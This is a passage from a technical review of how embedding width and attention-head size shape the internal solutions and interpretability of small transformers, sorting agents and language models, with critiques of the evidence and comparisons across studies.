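A sorting agent also has to turn the ordered row into a choice of swap, which takes more dimensions. At length 6, there are five differences between neighbouring attention values. These can vary independently, so the vector that carries them to the output layer needs at least five dimensions.

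Six dimensions are enough for the whole method, with one for the number's value and one for each of the five possible swaps. A position's embedding has +1 in the coordinate of the swap where it is on the left and −1 in the coordinate of the swap where it is on the right. The head sums these entries weighted by attention, so each swap's coordinate receives the attention weight on the left position minus the weight on the right position. The query can get its constant from the last position's −1.

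With three numbers, the same construction uses three dimensions. For the list 3 1 2, with scores equal to the numbers, the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The coordinate for the first swap is 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58, and the coordinate for the second is 0.09 − 0.24 = −0.15. The agent correctly swaps 3 and 1.

This design scores 100 per cent on all three metrics with d = 6 at length 6 and d = 8 at length 8. Since the method fits in 6 dimensions at length 6, lack of room cannot explain why order agreement at that length kept rising from dimension 6 to 30. Either training found the method more often or more exactly when it had spare dimensions, or the vectors were also used for something else.

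One such demand comes from the training algorithm. The vector that selects the swap also feeds a second output layer, the critic, which predicts future reward. A good prediction depends on how many pairs in the whole list are out of order, which the five differences do not give directly. In a narrow agent, encoding this information for the critic could distort the ordering. Giving the critic its own network would show whether this happens, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test for it.

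A narrow model can also be very easy to interpret. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-head transformer with d = d_k = 2 to output the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appears in a sequence. Training reduced its error after plus signs from about 90 per cent to nearly zero. The even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the odd numbers sit close together in the centre, and the plus sign lies far from both. The eight position embeddings form a ladder in the correct order. Because every vector is a point in a plane, they could draw each step of the attention computation without compressing the vectors. However, they studied only one model on one task, and that model has a feed-forward layer with 32 neurons, which the sorting agents lack.

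### What agents would score without the swap rule

High agreement with the swap rule is partly to be expected, because even an agent that picks at random among the correct swaps would sometimes follow the rule if its attention row were perfectly ordered. If only one neighbouring pair is out of order, the agent has to swap it, and that pair also has the largest drop. If D pairs are out of order, the agent picks the largest drop with probability 1/D, and one of the two largest with probability 2/D when D is at least 2.

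Of the 719 unsorted lists of length 6, the numbers with one, two, three, four and five such pairs are 57, 302, 302, 57 and 1. The expected top-1 score is therefore

(57 + 302/2 + 302/3 + 57/4 + 1/5) / 719 ≈ 0.45.

The same calculation for the other cases gives these baselines:

| | Length 6, top 1 | Length 6, top 2 | Length 8, top 1 | Length 8, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any swap at random | 20% | 40% | 14% | 29% |
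| Random correct swap, perfectly ordered row | 45% | 82% | 31% | 61% |
| Trained agents with high accuracy | 76.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 92.5% |

The top-2 score at length 6 is only 12 points above the baseline, the score an accurate agent would reach with no preference for large drops. The top-1 scores are much better evidence, especially at length 8, where they exceed the baseline by 46 points. The trained agents' rows were also not perfectly ordered, which would probably lower the baseline. Since the reward does not favour large drops, a gap this large suggests that the agents' choices depend on the attention differences, or on something closely related to them.

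But the rule still mispredicts nearly one move in four, although these agents almost never make an incorrect swap. When an agent passes over the largest drop and makes a different correct move, its choice depends on something other than the ranking of drops. The value vectors and the output layer could both contribute, so the two observations describe only part of how the agents sort.

Across all agents, order agreement and the top-1 score have an r² of 0.56, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that either could stand in for the other. Some of this correlation would appear even if no agent followed the swap rule. For an agent that picks correct swaps at random, replacing an unrelated attention row with a perfectly ordered one raises the top-1 score from 20 to 45 per cent. The agreement between the two metrics is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent measurements would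 be.

### What the attention row can hide

The top-1 score also depends on whether the attention weights are taken before or after the softmax, which the paper leaves unclear. Its formula for the weights stops before the softmax, but its description of the results gives them values between 0 and 1, as the softmax would. Order agreement is the same either way. The largest drop can differ, because the softmax widens the gaps between high scores relative to those between low scores. Suppose the scores equal the numbers in the list 4 1 2 3 6 5. Before the softmax, the drop from 4 to 1 is three times as large as the drop from 6 to 5. After it, the drops are about 0.08 and 0.40, so the rule predicts a different swap.

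Order agreement can give a low score to an agent that follows the method exactly. Keys contain position embeddings as well as token embeddings, so each place in the list can add a fixed amount to its attention score. If the third place adds enough, a 2 there will get more attention than a 4 elsewhere. The value vectors can cancel this by making the third place's contribution correspondingly smaller, so that the agent chooses the same swaps as before. Order agreement would still count the misplaced pairs as errors.

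A row in exactly reverse order scores 0, even though it contains the same information as a correctly ordered row. Bhalla and colleagues found an average near 50 per cent at the lowest dimensions, which could come from agents with no ordering or from a mixture of ordered and reversed rows.

Plots for two agents show the attention each number receives across different lists. In both, average attention rises with the number. In the agent chosen at random from the accurate ones, attention varies widely around those averages, which could reflect position effects or a poor ordering. Averaging over positions before computing order agreement would help distinguish these explanations.

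### No test by intervention

Bhalla and colleagues compared the attention row with the agents' choices but did not change the row to see whether the choices followed. Their evidence therefore supports a mechanism that matches the agents' behaviour but does not establish that the agents use it. In a simple test, researchers could take a list with two out-of-order pairs and gradually change one attention score. If the agent uses the mechanism, it should switch to the other swap when that pair's drop becomes the larger one. Changes of the same size that leave the ranking of drops intact should not alter its choice.

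Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a larger transformer, with 48 layers and an embedding dimension of 1,600, trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. They found a direction in the model's vectors for almost every street intersection. To check whether the model used these directions, they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then reached the destination in at least one case.

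Further interventions showed that the map explained only part of the model's behaviour. The model also encoded the compass direction of the destination. Removing this directional information left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. The sorting agents could work similarly, with the attention row showing which swaps are correct and another part of the computation selecting one of them.

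The taxi model also gives a reason to doubt that training spreads features out whenever there is room. It represented 4,516 intersections, and 90 per cent of the variation among their directions lay in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. On unusually long and difficult routes, interference between these overlapping directions caused many of the model's illegal moves. But intersections that allowed the same moves tended to have similar directions, so mistaking one for another was often harmless.

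### Other things that grew with the dimension

Because the key dimension (d_k) equals the embedding dimension (d) in every agent, the experiment cannot show which of the two made attention more orderly. Testing agents with d_k fixed at 6 and increasing values of d would separate the two effects.

Adding dimensions also adds weights. The query, key and value matrices together contain 3d² weights, which is 108 at d = 6, 2,700 at d = 30 and 49,152 at d = 128. Networks with more weights are often easier to train whatever their width, so a fair test of width would compare wide agents with narrow ones that have the same number of weights, with the extra weights placed in a feed-forward layer, for example.

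Bhalla and colleagues measured accuracy on all possible lists, the same set used for training. For lists of length 6, a million training steps amount to about 1,400 steps per list, and an agent with d = 30 has more weights than there are lists. An agent could therefore reach perfect accuracy with a good deal of memorisation. The researchers suggest that more structured representations might transfer better to longer lists or be more robust to noise, but they did not test either possibility. Testing agents on lists excluded from training would show whether those with more structured representations had learned something more general.

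Restricting the length-8 results to accurate agents also excludes more than 60 per cent of the agents, even above dimension 16. The remaining agents may differ from the excluded ones in ways unrelated to dimension, such as a lucky starting point. Nearly all agents succeeded at length 6, so those results largely avoid this problem and are better evidence that order agreement rises with dimension.

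### Related experiments

No direct replication of the sorting study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest independent test is *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026). Its models have two layers with one head each and no position embeddings. They receive 16 different numbers and are trained to output them one at a time from smallest to largest, by predicting the correct next number at each step.

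When the researchers deleted the second attention layer from trained models, some still sorted perfectly and others failed almost completely, depending largely on the embedding dimension. At each dimension, they classified 70 models that had successfully learned to sort numbers from 1 to 256. At dimension 32, every model needed both attention layers, and at 80 none did. Models that needed both layers and models that didn't were equally common at a dimension of about 61.

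This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's that width beyond the minimum changes how a model works, because it comes from an intervention. It does not show that the change makes models better organised. The one-layer solution that wide models tended to learn worked at the training length but failed on longer lists, while the narrower models' two-layer solution worked on both. At the training length, attention in the one-layer solution was also more diffuse, with noticeable weight on about 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.5 in each layer of the two-layer solution. Wide models therefore used fewer parts, but their attention patterns identified the next number less clearly.

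The effect also depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, the models sorted longer lists at every width tested, whether or not they used the second layer.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, measured something closer to order agreement. They divided the values of wave-shaped sequences into bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained two-layer, one-head transformers to continue the sequences. As in the sorting task, the model had to learn the order of the tokens from the data. They then looked for the direction in the embedding space along which the tokens came closest to their true order. The fit improved up to an embedding dimension of about 8 and then levelled off. With 7,000 tokens, a dimension of 768 was little better than 32, and possibly worse, while reducing the vocabulary to 128 tokens improved the fit greatly.

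As in the sorting study, the curve rises and then plateaus, but it levels off much earlier. Liu and colleagues also note that when there are more dimensions than tokens, a fitted direction can match any order, even if the embeddings are random. This weakens Bhalla and colleagues' argument that an ordered attention row implies that training has arranged the number embeddings by size along a consistent direction. In an agent with at least six dimensions, six random embeddings will almost always have such a direction already, and the query and key matrices only need to select it. With two dimensions, training usually has to move the embeddings, which may be one reason narrow agents are less orderly.

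Training data can also change a model's internal structure while the width stays fixed. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer models with d = 96 and two heads of 48 dimensions to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, each head handled its own ranges of numbers. When they were 2.2 apart on average, one head copied numbers to the output and the other suppressed them.

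During training, the ranks of the heads' combined matrices fell from their starting value of 48, so these models also ended up using fewer dimensions than they had. Unlike in the sorting agents, each number attended mainly to the next larger number in the list, because that was the next output. An attention row that orders the whole list suits an agent that has to choose a swap, but other versions of sorting lead to other structures.

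### Extra width as a cheap route to interpretability

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that making a model wider than necessary might be an easy way to make its learned behaviour more interpretable without losing performance. They cite studies of language models, including one that compared models with brain recordings, as precedents for the effect of width. The abstract in the NeurIPS listing concludes that model size "improves interpretability", while the full paper's abstract refers to "representation quality". Both claims go beyond the measurements, which show only how well one proposed description fits agents of different widths.

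For these agents, the extra width has almost no downside and brings a modest benefit. At a dimension of 30, a person who reads the attention row of a length-6 agent will order about 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and the swap rule will correctly predict about three moves in four. The results don't justify going much beyond 30. It is also unclear whether the narrower agents were hard to interpret or just followed a different method, because Bhalla and colleagues identified the two patterns in agents that mostly had more than the minimum width, then applied the same metrics to all of them. A different description, chosen to fit the six-dimensional agents, might predict their moves equally well.

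Changing the scale of the initial random weights is another easy way, besides changing the width, to influence which solution training finds. In one set of sorting models with a fixed width, Gatmiry and colleagues found that 26 per cent used both attention layers when both layers started at a scale of 0.01. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased the share to 100 per cent, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

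## Other small models in which dimension changes the internal solution

In the sorting experiment, attention became more orderly as the dimension grew past the minimum, but the experiment could not show why. Other small models can help, because the researchers who built them know what structure a good solution should contain. Extra dimensions might change a model in four ways, each with its own prediction:

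| Explanation | What extra dimensions do | What should happen inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Features no longer have to share directions | Features separate as the dimension grows, until each has its own direction |
| Easier optimisation | Training finds a good solution sooner or more often | Narrow models that succeed after longer training look like wide ones |
| More equivalent solutions | More sets of weights produce the same outputs | Runs differ more from one another, and some are harder to read |
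| Unused dimensions | Training leaves the extra room empty | The part of the model that does the work stays the same |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### When sharing a dimension pays

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show interference in its simplest form. In their network with five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of features changed in steps as they became rarer. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

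The example by Shi and colleagues of two features in opposite directions along one line also shows when sharing is worthwhile. Each feature is present independently with probability p, always at strength 1. If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second whenever that one is present, so its average squared error is p. If it stores both, it misses them only when they occur together and cancel, so the average error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below ½. (If the network guesses the average value for the feature it doesn't store, sharing wins only below ⅓.)

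When each feature is present one time in a hundred, storing only one of two features in a single dimension gives an error of 0.01, and storing both gives 0.0002. A second dimension would let the network separate the two features and remove the remaining 0.0002. But if the network has left out a third feature that is equally rare and important, using the new dimension for that feature would reduce the error by 0.01, 50 times as much. In this model, extra dimensions therefore go to new features first, and they separate the stored features only when few others are left to store. A sorting agent could reach that point quickly because it has only six or eight numbers to represent, while a language model may never reach it.

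Superposition depends on training settings as well as dimension. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on 1,000 features and varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. At a fixed width, changing the weight decay changed how many features the models stored. A fair test of width therefore has to hold training settings constant.

### Counting with fewer dimensions than tokens

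Attention models have a similar shortage of dimensions when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding dimension. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in its sequence, and found two methods that work. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

In relation-based counting, attention does most of the computation by comparing tokens. Suppose every sequence begins with a special marker, and each token divides its attention evenly between the marker and all tokens identical to itself. The marker then gets ½ of the attention from A, which occurs once, ⅓ from each D, which occurs twice, and ¼ from each B, which occurs three times. A single neuron in the feed-forward layer can convert the marker's share into a count for any token.

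Inventory-based counting needs a feed-forward layer with one neuron for every token in the vocabulary. Attention mixes the tokens in the sequence, and the neuron for the current token measures how much of that token is in the mixture. Ordinary softmax attention without a marker has to use this method because its weights always sum to one, so a direction that all tokens share comes out equally strong whatever the count.

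Behrens and colleagues varied the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and sequences of ten. At an embedding dimension of 32 or more, every token can have its own perpendicular direction. For smaller dimensions, they calculated where perfect accuracy is still possible:

| Attention | Hidden neurons | Embedding dimension needed |
|---|---|---|
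| No softmax | 1 | 30 |
| No softmax | 32 | 12 |
| Softmax, with marker | 1 | 8 |
| Softmax, no marker | 32 | 8 |

The trained models closely matched these thresholds. Without a softmax, a model with between 12 and 29 dimensions can still count perfectly, but by this analysis it needs more than one hidden neuron. The embedding dimension relative to the vocabulary size therefore limits which solutions a model can use. A softmax reduces the number of dimensions needed because it suppresses the small scores between different tokens, as it did for the eight tokens on a circle.

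The interference explanation fits only some of these results. In models without a softmax, trained on a vocabulary of 64, the overlaps between different tokens' embeddings varied more as the dimension fell, and the models made more errors. But the softmax models count well with embeddings that overlap heavily, so a model can perform a task perfectly without having clean embeddings.

The results also suggest that spare capacity can make a model's method harder to identify. Behrens and colleagues counted the strong directions in the feed-forward weights of accurate models with at least 32 hidden neurons. In models restricted to the inventory method, strength dropped after the 32nd direction, as expected if they store one detector per token. Some models that needed only a single neuron showed a similar pattern, and others fell in between, possibly because they combined both methods. This supports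 the explanation that extra capacity allows more equivalent solutions, although the spare capacity here was in the hidden neurons rather than the embeddings.

### Two variables in one attention head

The clearest evidence for less interference comes from an experiment that varied the head size but kept the embedding dimension at 32. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single heads to find one item among 16. Each item has a label and two hidden variables. The head receives a selector with the same two variables as one of the items and must output that item's label. In one version of the task, the two variables are lists of r₁ and r₂ independent entries, respectively, each +1 or −1.

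Lee and colleagues find where a trained head represents each variable by comparing keys that match the query on that variable with keys that don't. Suppose there are two variables, each either 1 or −1, and the query and key each list their two values. Multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of the key gives a 2 × 2 table. The top-left product is always 1 if the first variable matches and −1 if it doesn't. The other three products average to zero because the values are otherwise random. Subtracting the average table for non-matching keys from the average table for matching keys leaves a single nonzero entry, 2, which belongs to the first variable. In a trained head, the variables lie along unknown directions, but the same subtraction recovers them, and the rank of the resulting table is the number of directions a variable occupies.

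When r₁ + r₂ was smaller than the head size, this method recovered the correct number of directions for both variables. When the sum was larger, the head compressed the variables into shared directions, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks. The heads reached about 99 per cent accuracy on this version of the task in both cases. For example, a head of size 8 could handle two variables with six entries each, even though it had too few dimensions to keep all twelve entries separate.

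The interference explanation predicts this pattern. Heads without enough room for every entry were already accurate, and heads with more room kept the variables separate. The embedding dimension never changed, so the effect must come from the key dimension. The sorting experiment could not distinguish the effects of these two dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also tested the directions by swapping the parts of two items' keys that encoded both variables. All the attention moved from the original item to the other one. Swapping the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

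But the heads with enough dimensions compared each +1 or −1 entry separately, whereas the researchers had treated each variable as a unit. Since the entries are independent, nothing in the task favours grouping them. A person looking for two variables in such a head could instead find ten or more clean, separate comparisons.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two released language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in Llama pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In these heads, each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up a single direction. Exchanging the components in the five-dimensional space of these directions moved some, but not all, of the attention from one category to another, so the heads must also use something else.

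Other heads connect objects with boxes after reading sentences such as "the jam is in box Z". They use the order of the pairs, which usually took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which usually took nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to a different box. Llama's heads have 128 dimensions, so these two features fill about a tenth of the space. Part of the attention scores remains unexplained, and the other dimensions could be empty or hold features that the researchers did not look for. Lee and colleagues leave open how often features share directions in real models.

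### Wider models that learned faster

Greater width can also help a model learn a task without any sign that it changes the solution. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on two kinds of random sequences. Each symbol depends only on the one before it in the simpler kind, and on the previous three in the harder kind. The rules are new for every sequence, so the model has to infer them from the context. For the harder kind, it can find earlier occurrences of the last three symbols and count what came next.

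With an embedding dimension of 30, models with six layers and six heads learned the simpler sequences but not the harder ones. All the wider models learned both, and they learned faster as the dimension grew. The trend was weaker in models with eight or twelve layers.

Above the minimum dimension, more dimensions mainly made training faster, as the easier-optimisation explanation predicts. If the sorting result has the same cause, narrow agents' attention should become more orderly with longer training. However, Deora and colleagues compared only the models' outputs with the tallies, so they could have missed changes in internal structure. As in the sorting experiment, the wider models also had larger heads and more weights.

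Training data mattered as well as width. A model trained only on the harder sequences did not switch to the simpler tally when given a simple sequence, but the same type of model did switch after training on both kinds.

### Neurons that mix features by accident

A model can mix features in one neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues attribute this finding to Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who called it incidental polysemanticity. (A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features.) At the start of training, random weights can happen to favour the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages each feature to use few neurons, can then keep both features on that neuron.

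A simplified calculation shows how slowly extra width would solve this problem. If each of 100 features lands on a neuron at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is 4,950 (the number of possible pairs, 100 × 99/2) divided by the number of neurons. That is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons and about five with 1,000. Reducing it to one takes nearly 5,000 neurons, or about 50 per feature.

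These accidents make neurons harder to read, but they may not affect token embeddings in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that activation functions single out individual neurons, whereas a token's vector has no preferred axes. A coordinate of that vector can therefore mix several features even when the features' directions don't overlap. Incidental polysemanticity is strong evidence that mixed neurons don't prove a model is too narrow, but weaker evidence about how features share a token's vector.

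### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. Small networks often learn it by placing the numbers on a circle, and researchers have described two ways they then compute the sum from those positions.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their sum, 420°, is the same angle as 60°, the position of 2. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do.

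The Pizza algorithm instead adds the two points as arrows from the centre. For 8 and 6, the result points to 210°, half of 420°. For 1 and 1, which also add to 2, it points the opposite way, to 30°. Both results lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 10 and 4 because their arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. Additional circles, with the numbers in a different order, can help with such pairs.

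*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports sharp transitions between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as model width and attention strength change. Many of the models ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the earlier study also found both algorithms in the same network.

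Here, width helps determine which of two methods a model learns, and both can be described. The arrangement of the embeddings doesn't show which one it learned, because both methods start from numbers on a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that they differ in what happens after attention. It also reports that the same simple formula describes first-layer neurons well across several architectures, so the models may differ less than the methods' two names suggest. Orderly embeddings are therefore not enough to identify an algorithm, and the same caution applies to an orderly attention row.

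Networks of the same width can also differ because of their random starting weights. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained two-layer transformers on modular division with 97 numbers, replacing the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. One model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but its embeddings showed no circle, and a linear probe trained on its internal vectors got only about 20 per cent right. With other random seeds, the circle appeared and the probe succeeded.

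Saurez and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear output layer allows solutions that a linear one would rule out. This supports the explanation that there are more equivalent solutions, although here the extra solutions come from the output layer, not the width. An experiment on width therefore needs many runs at each size, because with only one, a difference between random seeds could look like an effect of width.

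### More width, fewer connections

If training can reach more solutions in a wider model, a second constraint might make it more likely to reach one that people can interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

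To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance.

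The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole context. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found these mistakes even in the complete model, and similarly capable dense models had the same weakness. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is much stronger evidence for the account than fitting the original examples. But they analysed only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple.

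When Gao and colleagues increased the hidden dimension and held the number of nonzero weights constant, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. A wider model can place the same number of connections in more positions, and each neuron has fewer of them. This is some of the best evidence that a larger dimension can improve interpretability, but only when the number of connections is limited.

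Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can describe single weights in such models. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. The rule passed if the first restoration undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, the second undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

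| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same architecture and stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31 per cent of weights have a short description, which matches neither column. The stricter figures are safer to rely on, and the fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they share an architecture and training data. A passing rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The study did not vary width, so it is evidence for limiting connections, not for adding dimensions.

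Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) separated the two effects more directly in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained five-layer models on children's stories, keeping the embedding dimension at 256 and varying the width of the feed-forward layers. They limited how many neurons could be active at once instead of removing weights. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron and then predict from that description whether the neuron would respond to new examples. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

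| Feed-forward neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Making the layer 32 times wider raised the score by 10 points, and limiting its activity raised it by another 20. The first gain is consistent with less interference, but it is small for so much extra width. The second suggests that neurons need some pressure during training to take on narrow roles. Extra width still helped offset the performance lost to the limit. By the researchers' fitted formula, a layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to perform as well with 8 active neurons as with 64.

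Some of the width went unused, as in the models that picked the largest of four numbers using mainly one of their 32 dimensions. With 8,192 neurons and eight active at once, 3.5 per cent of the neurons were almost never active. Doubling the width raised that share to 22.9 per cent, even though training restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps.

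## Language models trained at several hidden and head sizes

Unlike the sorting agents, language models have no dimension at which they reach full accuracy. Their loss, which measures how little probability they give to the correct next token, keeps falling as they grow. Most researchers therefore compare models with similar numbers of parameters to see which hidden and head sizes work best.

### Head size in BERT

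Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested their low-rank theorem by training versions of BERT-large with a hidden size of 1,024 and 336 million parameters. They divided each attention layer into 8, 16 or 32 heads. They first trained the models on general text from Wikipedia and books, then on two tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the words in a passage that answer a question, and the F1 score measures how well those words match the correct answer. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

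| Heads | Head size | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

Making the heads four times smaller lowered F1 by 0.44 points, with a reported uncertainty of 0.08 to 0.15 on each score. The effect is probably real but small. Either BERT rarely needs the attention patterns that small heads cannot produce, or its other heads and layers make up for their absence.

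The researchers then stopped setting the head size to d/h. They halved the hidden size to 512, fixed the head size at 128 and added heads. F1 rose from 89.6 with 8 heads to 90.95 with 32. The 32-head model scored slightly higher than the usual 16-head BERT-large, which reached 90.61, and had 5 per cent fewer parameters.

This mostly moved parameters into the attention layers. Thirty-two heads of 128 dimensions each have a total key dimension of 4,096, eight times the hidden size. The attention matrices in each layer contain about 8.4 million weights, twice as many as in BERT-large. A hidden size of 512 was enough only because the attention layers were much larger.

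Two of the smaller models have the same hidden size, total key dimension (2,048) and number of parameters (218 million), and differ only in how they divide the key dimension among heads. The model with sixteen heads of 128 scored 90.43 and the one with eight heads of 256 scored 90.33, a difference within the uncertainty. Both had an MNLI accuracy of 83.9.

On LM1B, a language modelling benchmark, six-layer models with a hidden size of 256 and 32-dimensional heads did better than standard models with a hidden size of 512 and the same number of parameters. The paper's recommended head size is the sequence length, which was up to 256 tokens here, so these heads were far smaller than recommended. The result supports choosing the head size separately from the hidden size, but not setting it to the sequence length.

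Larger heads also did better in a newer comparison, but by even less. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, trained three GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and 124 million parameters. The loss was 3.5707 with 6 heads of 128 dimensions, 3.5752 with 12 heads of 64 and 3.5780 with 24 heads of 32. The 0.007 gap between the largest and smallest heads could be chance, since *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that changing the random seed alone shifts the loss by about 0.02 in its own models.

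### The sizes that designers choose

Designers usually keep heads at 64 or 128 dimensions and widen a model by adding more of them. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in research on width. Designers did not adopt the rule of matching head size to sequence length, which would require heads with thousands of dimensions in current models.

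Released model families also tend to keep head size constant as the models grow. The Qwen2.5 models that Chen and colleagues analysed have 128-dimensional heads at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and only the 0.5-billion model uses 64. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) lists a hidden size of 960 with 15 heads for SmolLM2-360M, and 2,048 with 32 heads for SmolLM2-1.7B. If head size is hidden size divided by the number of heads, both models have 64-dimensional heads.

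In some released models, the total key dimension no longer equals the hidden size. Google's Gemma 7B has a hidden size of 3,072 but 16 heads of 256 dimensions, for a total key dimension of 4,096. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B has a hidden size of 1,024 and a total key dimension of 2,048.

Hidden size is also a poor indicator of a model's total parameter count. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model that has a hidden size of 4,096 to a 120-billion-parameter model that has a hidden size of 2,880. The larger one is a mixture-of-experts model, which spreads its parameters over many feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of those blocks for each token.

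### Giving different layers different heads

Most models use the same heads in every layer. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation of Parameters in Transformers*, ask whether they should. They first study an early layer that has to collect information from several previous tokens. If H heads of size d_k work on retrieving one token, and the token's original vector has length t, their bound on the error for that token is roughly

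√(1 − d_k/t) + 1.3/H.

The first term is the information lost by compressing the token into a smaller head, and it is zero once d_k reaches t. The second falls as more heads combine to pick out the right position. When the total head dimension is fixed, reducing one term increases the other.

In one example, the layer must add up the previous four tokens, each of length 8, with a budget of 256. In a numerical search, the bound was lowest with eight heads of eight dimensions for each token, which makes each head just large enough to hold a whole token. Using 16 heads of four dimensions instead would halve the bound's second term, from about 0.17 to 0.08, but raise its first term from 0 to 0.71.

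The researchers also prove that enlarging heads brings diminishing returns, especially on long sequences. They suggest saving parameters by using smaller heads in later layers, where previous work on a regression task found that the model relied mostly on a single head. Their evidence is proofs and simulations that measure error on simplified tasks. The formula is also an upper bound, so the allocation that minimises it may not be best for a real model.

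### Hidden size against depth

A standard transformer with L layers and hidden size d has about 12Ld² parameters, not counting the embeddings. Doubling the hidden size without adding parameters therefore requires removing three quarters of the layers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the balance between depth and hidden size has little effect on loss when the total number of parameters is held roughly fixed. A model with 6 layers and a hidden size of 4,288 reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 layers and a hidden size of 1,600. Varying the number of heads also changed the loss by only a few per cent.

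But it takes many more parameters to lower the loss by even a few per cent. In the paper's fit, loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so a 3 per cent reduction would take nearly 50 per cent more parameters.

The best ratio of hidden size to number of layers also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that it was about five for models of images and mathematics, and at least ten times that for language models.

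In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) measured both loss and compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, such as understanding "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as a subject. They trained models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters with different numbers of layers. Deeper models generalised better, even than shallower models with equal language modelling performance. Most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and even the deepest models failed on new sentence structures.

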